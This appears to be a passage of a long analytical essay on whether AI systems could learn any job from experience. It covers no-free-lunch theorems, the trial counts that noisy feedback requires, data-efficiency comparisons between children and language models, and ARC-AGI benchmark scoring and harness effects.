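The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out a general learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two versions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. In one, from the 1990s, every learner is right about unseen yes-or-no cases exactly half the time, averaged over all possible problems. In the other, every learner has some problem on which it does badly and a different learner does perfectly.

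A small example shows why the first result holds. A learner knows the answers to three yes-or-no questions and has to guess two more. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, whatever the first three answers were, then any guess about either question is right in two cases out of four, and knowing the first three answers doesn't help. With ten possible answers per question, the learner would be wrong 90% of the time, according to the general formula in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011).

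The standard reply is that real-world problems aren't distributed this way. Treating all possible answers as equally likely makes almost every problem a random one. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, so there is hardly ever a pattern to learn. Real data are full of patterns. To show how widely these patterns are shared, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the "images" had no spatial structure. They also found that language models favoured simple sequences over complicated ones, even before training.

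For similar reasons, Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since they weight simple environments more heavily. Chollet instead concludes from it that human intelligence, like the human body, is adapted to a limited range of conditions, though it copes with far more than evolution prepared it for. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb.

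The argument continued in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". A paper covered in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* uses the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that claim true generality.

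The keystone claim covers skills that some goal or job requires. The no free lunch theorem would refute the claim if it covered every conceivable problem, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular job is beyond a good learner. If people have learned a job from experience, it must have some structure to learn. Hassabis's condition about data is a more serious obstacle, because a pattern may exist but take a very long time to detect in noisy data.

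### How many trials noise demands

Suppose one way of doing a job succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 55% of the time, and each attempt reveals only success or failure. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual formula for the number of trials of each method is:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560*

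The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% thresholds. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the difference between the two success rates. The learner needs about 1,600 trials of each method. The next table applies the formula to other differences, for a learner that makes one attempt at a time.

| Success rates | Trials of each method | Total time at one minute per trial | Total time at one week per trial |
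|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 3 hours | 3.5 years |
| 60% and 50% | 380 | 13 hours | 15 years |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 2 days | 60 years |
| 51% and 50% | 39,200 | 54 days | 1,500 years |

Even the best learner is limited by the information in its results. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves a minimum for the average number of trials that any method needs to find the better of two options with a given reliability. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015) sets out how this minimum grows with the inverse square of the difference between the options, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the minimum. The same mathematics applies when a company shows visitors two versions of a web page, the example in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (2014). The company can often save trials by stopping as soon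 as the results are clear enough, but the average number of trials can't fall below the minimum.

These thresholds are stricter than many jobs require, because a learner can become useful long before it could prove that it had chosen correctly. A learner that tried each method 100 times and chose the one with more successes would pick the 55% method about 76% of the time, and after 500 trials of each, it would do so about 94% of the time. A wrong choice would mean only five fewer successes in every hundred attempts.

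Prior knowledge also reduces the number of trials needed. A learner that has seen a hundred similar choices may have good reason to expect one method to work better before it tries either, and may then need only a few results to choose between them. This is an advantage of the broad training that Amodei favours.

Richer feedback can help even more. A success or failure conveys at most one bit of information, while an editor who explains why a paragraph is dull conveys much more. An advertiser can likewise record each customer's response instead of waiting to see whether the whole campaign met its target. If each campaign reaches 1,000 customers and their responses are independent, two campaigns with each method provide 2,000 trials of each, and the advertiser gets the answer in four weeks instead of 60 years. In practice, customers in the same week share the same news, weather and prices,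 so 1,000 responses provide less information than 1,000 independent trials.

### Skills with slow, rare or missing feedback

Hiring shows how slow feedback limits any learner. Suppose a firm hires one person a week and wants to know which of two interview methods is better at finding people who will still be there a year later. If the true rates are 50% and 55%, the firm needs about 60 years of hiring to tell them apart, plus another year to see whether the last recruits stay. The labour market will have changed long before then, so the answer may no longer be true. An employer that hires 3,000 people a year could find out in about two years. However efficient a learner they use, neither firm learns anything from its first hire until a year has passed.

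Rare events make the problem worse. To be 95% confident that a procedure fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a learner needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A program that sorts invoices can make that many attempts, but a bank that wants to learn from experience which of two policies better protects it in a financial crisis may get only a handful of trials in a century. Running more copies of the learner won't produce more crises. Simulations can provide extra practice, but only to the extent that their builders already understand how crises unfold.

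Some feedback never arrives. For example, an editor who rejects a draft doesn't find out how readers would have received it. Chollet's formalism allows for feedback that comes late or contains no information. A step that provides no information adds nothing to the system's experience, and learning more efficiently can't make up for that.

In an extreme case from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, and gives the player the note for answering yes. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering yes every time, but the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes to that one. Nothing in the first twelve rounds could have warned the player, and someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might answer no and survive.

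People face the same limits, so noise and slow feedback rarely explain on their own why a person can do a job that an AI system can't. If an experienced recruiter really is good at choosing staff, she didn't learn it by counting outcomes in thousands of trials. She must have started with useful knowledge about people or picked up clues that a record of who stayed and who left doesn't contain. An AI system that lacks her skill may need that knowledge and those clues more than it needs a better learning algorithm. But if the interview contains no clues about which recruits will stay, even a better learner can't predict it.

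## Comparisons between human learners and AI systems

A person who learns something from less practice than a machine may be the better learner, but may also have known more at the start or received richer evidence. Researchers who compare people with AI systems have to tell these explanations apart, which is hardest for language, where machines get vastly more practice than people.

### Words heard and tokens read

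Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) estimates about 19 million for the first four years, and *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million as a rough upper limit by age three. By college age, a person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

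Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The table shows how long a person would take to hear as many words at 30,000 a day, the rate assumed in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025).

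| Model | Training tokens | Years of listening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 8 billion | 730 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | 164,000 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 3 million |

V4-Pro's training text is about 94,000 times as long as everything a college-age adult has heard or read. This figure counts each token as a word, but a token is often only part of one, so the true ratio is somewhat lower. The developer chose to use this much text, and a model may need much less to reach any particular level of skill. V4-Pro also learned more programming languages, law and chemistry than any one person knows. A fairer test gives a model about as many words as a child hears and measures what it learns from them.

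### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM has run this test since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. Since 2025, a model may also process no more than ten times its word limit in total, which allows ten passes through a training text of the maximum size. The competition's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

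In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared the best models. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words. With twice that input, GPT-BERT came fairly close to an adult's score.

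The competition's 2024 rules allowed any number of passes through the text, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Small models also did poorly on harder grammar. GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65% on a test of constructions that children rarely hear, and small models hardly beat chance at forming questions, however much text they had within the 100-million-word limit. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require "inhuman amounts of data". Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the first competition, conclude more favourably that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Both conclusions can be true, because a model can master much of English grammar without mastering all of it.

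Progress since 2024 has been slow. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that the winner of the Strict track averaged 58.4 on the language tests, while versions of GPT-BERT, an older design, reached 63.0 when they retrained it under the new limit on repetition. The Strict-Small winner scored 58.3, and the best retrained GPT-BERT scored 57.3. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a fourth competition with an added track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same limits on repetition for the English tracks.

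The 2026 entries so far show modest gains over GPT-2, the organisers' simple baseline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn how to divide words into tokens. These models raised the Strict score on BLiMP from 74.7% to 78.2%. In Strict-Small, a model from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 72.3%, against 65.2% for the baseline. That score placed it eighth of 127 on BLiMP when the paper appeared in September.

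These small models also lack robust in-context learning, which matters for learning on the job. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing them with examples in the context window, but concluded that 100 million words are too few for this ability to develop. They cite research which found that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 7 to 14 times the number of words a college-age adult has experienced. A large model's quick learning within a session therefore depends on extensive, slow training beforehand.

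### Children get faster at learning words

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, but a few years later she may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank measured this change using vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word (the probability that she does, divided by the probability that she doesn't) grow with her age, *t*, as follows:

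*odds ∝ t^κ*

If κ (kappa) is 1, a child who has listened for twice as long has twice the odds. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even a κ of 10 would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, each time a child's age doubled. He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found that κ was about 1, which means the models kept learning without getting better at it.

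The claim that learning efficiency and continual learning could supply all other capabilities requires a learner like the child, whose earlier learning makes later learning easier. But some of the child's acceleration may come from brain maturation, since memory and processing speed also improve at this age. Frank cautions that his evidence is a statistical fit, and that parents' reports partly reflect how readily a child speaks. His comparison also provides little evidence about how quickly a large trained model can learn a new word within its context window.

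### Hours needed to learn a video game

The comparison was once equally lopsided in reinforcement learning. DeepMind's DQN agent, built in the 2010s, trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game, which *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) calculates is about 925 hours of play. The people it was compared with had practised for two hours. Later agents used up to 100 billion frames, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). At 60 frames a second, that is about 53 years of play.

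*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* then introduced EfficientZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its actions and so could plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its median score slightly exceeded the human one. In the same year, *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) compared people with several agents on 90 simple games. One agent, EMPA, was built with human-like ways of reasoning about objects and goals. On 79 of the games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. By the study's estimate, such abilities could make reinforcement learning up to a thousand times more efficient.

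People also start with a lot of useful knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), forty players finished an unfamiliar game in just under a minute. The researchers then changed a game's graphics, for example by disguising objects, so that players could no longer rely on what they knew about the world. Some of these changes raised the time people needed from about 2 minutes to over 20. People were still much faster than the agents of the day, but they had lost much of their advantage.

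Recent studies test language models that can read a game's screen or rules. In *AI GameStore* (February 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each averaged less than 10% of the human score on 100 games. Many models also took at least 20 minutes to complete two minutes of play.

Newer models have done better on other games. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) recruited 21 to 30 college students for each of its games, whose rules both people and models had to discover. The best student beat Claude Opus 5.5 in two games and lost to it in two others. The best student is a demanding standard, since ordinary players often fail. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people solved 75% of the levels across twelve unfamiliar games, but only 49% in the hardest game.

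Practice at some games can also help with others. *Game2Player* (2026) trained small open models on a set of games, which raised their scores by more than 20 points on a benchmark that included none of those games. One of the models came close to Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is the kind of transfer that Amodei expects from broad training, though it isn't learning in deployment, because the developers supplied the practice.

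### Whether pretraining is experience or prior knowledge

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a language model both learn a new editing style from ten 500-word examples. Whether the person or the model learns more efficiently depends on when we start counting the data each has learned from.

| What counts as experience | Model | Person | Model's words per human word |
|---|---|---|---|
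| Everything since training began or the person was born | 33 trillion | 350 million | 94,000 |
| Only the ten examples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| The examples for the model, a lifetime for the person | 5,000 | 350 million | 0.000014 |

The last row is unfair because it counts the person's education as practice but doesn't count the model's. The first row may also be unfair, because it leaves out what evolution supplied. A neural network starts with random weights, but no animal's brain starts with random connections, and an infant inherits both a brain structure and a timetable for developing it.

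A person can't inherit a store of knowledge like a model's, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. DeepSeek says its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up about 2,000 times as much space. The genome has room for a good way of learning and some useful biases, but for very little of what an educated adult knows.

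Words are also only part of a child's experience. A child often sees a ball while hearing the word "ball", then throws it and watches it bounce. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) tested what the words alone could teach by training small models on transcripts of home recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. One GPT-2 model trained on all the families' transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens, scored 67% on a grammar test where guessing gets 50%. It remained at chance on a test of everyday knowledge about the physical and social world. Sight can't account for the whole difference between children and models, because children born blind also become fluent speakers.

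Chollet's formula is sensitive to the same choice. In the earlier example, the system that started with 900 of a solution's 1,000 bits scored about 0.05. Suppose that system is a language model and the 900 bits came from pretraining. If those bits count as experience instead of prior knowledge, and the model had to see each pretraining lesson 100 times, the score is 0.05 ÷ (90 + 0.05), or about 0.0006, roughly 95 times lower.

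For a system already in use, pretraining is best treated as prior knowledge, since it doesn't have to be repeated before the next task. The comparison should then count the examples the system needs after pretraining. But if a gap in the system's abilities remains until the developer trains a new model, that training should count too. The ratio of 94,000 is therefore weak evidence that a trained model will learn an office job slowly, but it is a reason to doubt that the model could learn something far from its training data as easily as a person does.

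### A design based on how children learn

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, March 2026) argues that developers do most of the learning on a model's behalf. They choose its data, decide the order of its training and check the results, and the model learns "essentially nothing" after deployment. This last claim overlooks in-context learning, but it is accurate about the model's weights. The paper proposes a three-part system that would take over these tasks from developers.

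System A learns from observation by predicting what it will see or hear next. Infants seem to learn this way when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language. System A can learn from very large amounts of data, but it can't choose what to observe and is poor at distinguishing causes from coincidences. System B learns from action, the way a toddler learns to walk. It can find new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts.

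Learning by watching and learning by acting could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A robot that had learned by watching could predict the effects of its movements, so it would need fewer real attempts. It could also move around and handle things to collect the observations that would teach it most.

A controller, System M, would switch between Systems A and B. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, then direct information between A, B and a memory of past episodes. If a robot were learning to use a tool, M might have it watch a skilled person, switch to practice, and return to watching when its attempts kept failing. While the robot rested, M could replay remembered episodes for A and B to learn from, much as brains do during sleep.

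System M would not itself learn during the robot's lifetime. A separate process, modelled on evolution, would set M's rules and the starting state of A and B by simulating whole lives and favouring designs that did well. Dupoux and colleagues expect this to take millions of lives, each with millions of data points. Even a million lives with a million data points each would total a trillion data points, about the scale of Llama 2's training. The finished learner might be very efficient, but developing it would still require an enormous amount of experience, as pretraining does now.

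The proposal describes a design but reports no experiments, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away". That forecast applies to their own ambitious goal, and a less autonomous system might close many gaps sooner. Their diagnosis of current systems is more useful for testing the keystone claim. They say these systems can't select their own training data, switch between ways of learning or monitor their own performance. Without those abilities, even a model that learned quickly would need someone to notice each gap and arrange the practice.

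### Why people still have lasting gaps

People can learn many things from a few examples and keep learning for decades, which are the abilities the keystone claim is about. Yet every adult lacks some skills they would have liked to have, so fast, continual learning evidently isn't enough for an individual to acquire every skill they want.

People's skills transfer less than we might hope. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practiced repeating strings of digits. Over about 230 hours, he went from 7 digits to 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times, but he could still remember only about six letters. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviews research on whether chess, music and memory training improve thinking in general. Better-designed studies found smaller benefits, and the best found almost none.

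Expertise also takes years. For *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (2007), Gobet and Campitelli asked Argentine chess players how much they had practised. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

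Age limits language learning in particular. Between 6 and 12 months, infants get better at hearing the sounds of their native language and worse at hearing differences that it doesn't use. In *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition* (2018), Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker used an online grammar test taken by nearly 670,000 people to estimate that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17 and then drops suddenly. Van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data and disputed the sudden drop, finding a steadier decline in some groups. Adults do worse than children in both analyses.

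Lifespan is the limit on human learning that copying removes most easily. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours, enough to learn about seven skills as demanding as chess mastery. A developer could assign each skill to a different copy of an AI system, although combining what the copies learned is a separate problem, as discussed earlier.

Motivation is also less of a problem for software. Some students in *Learn2Play Bench* tested less or stopped testing in later rounds, which may partly explain their lower scores. An agent can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing, but its practice isn't necessarily useful. In games that stayed the same from round to round, the agents' successive attempts were more alike than the people's (average similarity of 0.66 versus 0.54).

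AI systems need not share the biological limits on human learning, but they may have similar ones. Neural networks can lose plasticity after long training, which at least superficially resembles the difficulty adults have learning a new language. Unlike a person, who cannot return to infancy, a network can be restored to an earlier state if its developer saves a copy of the weights, and then trained in a different direction.

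Weak transfer is harder to avoid, because it seems to come largely from the skills themselves. Much of a chess master's knowledge is about arrangements of chess pieces and does not help in diagnosing an illness, and a machine's knowledge of chess would be just as specific. Children's word learning and the gains in *Game2Player* show that transfer can be strong between related tasks. A machine may have to learn each unrelated skill nearly from scratch, but only once, because the learned skill can then be copied.

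The players who never became masters are harder to reconcile with the claim. Some may have started late or used poor methods, and others may have lacked talent. A thousand copies of such a player could practise for 25 million hours between them, but they would share whatever had held the original back. Human societies get round this partly because people differ, so someone else can become a master. Identical copies lack that variety unless their developer gives them different training or designs.

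## Benchmarks that measure learning in unfamiliar environments

A model that does well on a test may have learned the task during the test or already learned the answer in training. In 2019 Chollet tried to rule out stored answers with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of puzzles that each have their own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape has an inside and an outside.

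In a simple puzzle of this style, the first input is a black grid with a green square outline, and in the output the cells inside the outline are yellow. The cells just outside the outline stayed black, so the rule can't be that every black cell touching green turns yellow. It could still be to fill every green shape, but the second pair has two outlines, one with a gap, and only the inside of the unbroken one turned yellow. So the rule seems to be that black cells turn yellow if green completely encloses them. The test grid has a crooked loop, larger than anything in the examples, next to a long green line that encloses nothing. The correct answer fills the loop with yellow and leaves everything else unchanged.

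Two examples are too few for a statistical method to find the pattern, and memorising other puzzles helps little if the next one has a new rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that scores rose slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning first continued to do poorly on the puzzles, no matter how much text their developers trained them on.

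Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose once systems began to adapt during the test. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. That year's competition winner scored 24% on it. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

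### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. It uses games because the player has to go and find the evidence, as a new employee does, whereas a puzzle on paper provides it all at once. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level that introduces its basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

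The designers also tried to make each game new. As a practical test, they checked whether a single program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt, so the 100% figure is not an average score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but we should expect an average well below 100% if some testers failed to finish. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic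 Bridge, claims that people reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate.

### How the score works

The foundation hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI, according to its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives this formula for a single level:

*level score = [ the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a ]²*

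Here *a* is the number of actions the AI agent took, and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. People who gave up don't count towards *h*, which makes it a fairly demanding standard. Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, not 50%. The limit of 1.15 stops an agent that finds a loophole in one level from gaining too much credit. (The paper's text describes this as a maximum of 115%, but the formula as printed squares the limit, which gives about 132%.)

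Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The numbers of actions in this example are invented.

| Level | People's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.27 |
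| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The agent earns 4.33 points out of 15, or about 29%, although it finished four of the five levels. Its score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, here 10 out of 15, so it can't make up for an unfinished level by being very quick on the others. The final result is the average over all the games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the agent's score, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%.

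The score counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves isn't counted, so an agent could think for an hour before pressing a key without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs and leaves out time and computing power, much as Chollet's formula does.

### The results of 2026

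The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%. Alberto reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for the newest Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

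In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own context management. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The foundation now reports results from both harnesses, so these later scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they came from the standard harness.

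Many other models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same two tests. It seems that a model can be good at finding a rule in examples it is given and still do very poorly when it has to produce the examples by its own actions.

### What the harness lets a model remember

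OpenAI's employees had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not simple games. They found that the official harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids.

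They then turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other uses compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

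For Astra, the foundation ran both versions itself. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form the foundation can't read, and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

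| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. Oddly, it also scored higher with no effort than with low effort on the standard harness. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its working into its replies, which the harness retains.

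TNW also criticises a comparison that many outlets printed, including TNW itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes, and it considers the standard harness better for comparing companies. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings customers use. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

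The adapter seems to be the better measure of how fast a model can learn. On the standard harness, a model loses the reasoning behind its last move unless it wrote it down, whereas a human tester remembers hers. The foundation's paper gives a good argument against elaborate harnesses that contain advice about the games. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. Preserving a model's own reasoning adds no information about any game. Astra's weights were the same with the adapter and the standard harness, so the 37-point difference came from what the software allowed it to retain. A model can therefore look like a slow learner because the harness discards its reasoning after every move.

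Papers also disagree about what holds weaker models back. A person sees the grid as a picture, while the model reads it as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception wasn't the limit, since Opus 4.6 could win from text grids once it had the right strategy. But that shows only that Opus 4.6 could read that game's grids. If models misread other games' grids, low scores on those games are weak evidence that the models learn slowly.

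### Fewer actions, higher cost

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a strong model had learned a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

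But it was far more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. An employer who pays by the hour or by the token may care more about this cost than about the number of key presses. When each action is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, a learner that costs more to run but needs half as many experiments could be cheaper overall.

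### Training on similar games

A developer that wants a high score could build thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers did something similar with the earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and the developer can then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised on some that closely resemble those in the private test.

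As evidence, the foundation cites an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the standard ARC colouring. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, but not that Gemini had seen the private ones.

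The foundation made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones, and it refuses to report public scores on its official leaderboard. These precautions protect the answers, but the foundation can't inspect what a company trained its model on. Practice on similar games could teach a model habits that save actions in any game of this kind, such as trying each key once and watching what changes. *Game2Player* found that training small models on one set of games improved their performance on others.

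The practice would make a model's success less informative, because the benchmark measures the experience a player needs during the test but can't measure the preparation before it. The success would still be real, since people also have habits of this sort from years of ordinary life and video games.

Games outside the benchmark give some check on this. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model could still have read a great deal about the game's popular predecessor. Claude Opus 5.5's mixed results against students in *Learn2Play Bench* suggest that a near-perfect ARC score doesn't yet mean that a model is better than people at unfamiliar games in general.

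The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in about six months is also an example of developers closing a gap, since it came from new models replacing Opus 4.6, which didn't improve by playing. Within a single game, however, Astra learned on its own, without being told the rules.

### What a perfect score leaves untested

ARC-AGI-3 tests the premise about time under very favourable conditions. The games are short, and people who finished one took a median of 8.1 minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player sees it immediately. A single key press can therefore show what a key does, whereas the firm comparing interview methods couldn't tell from a single hire which method works better. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

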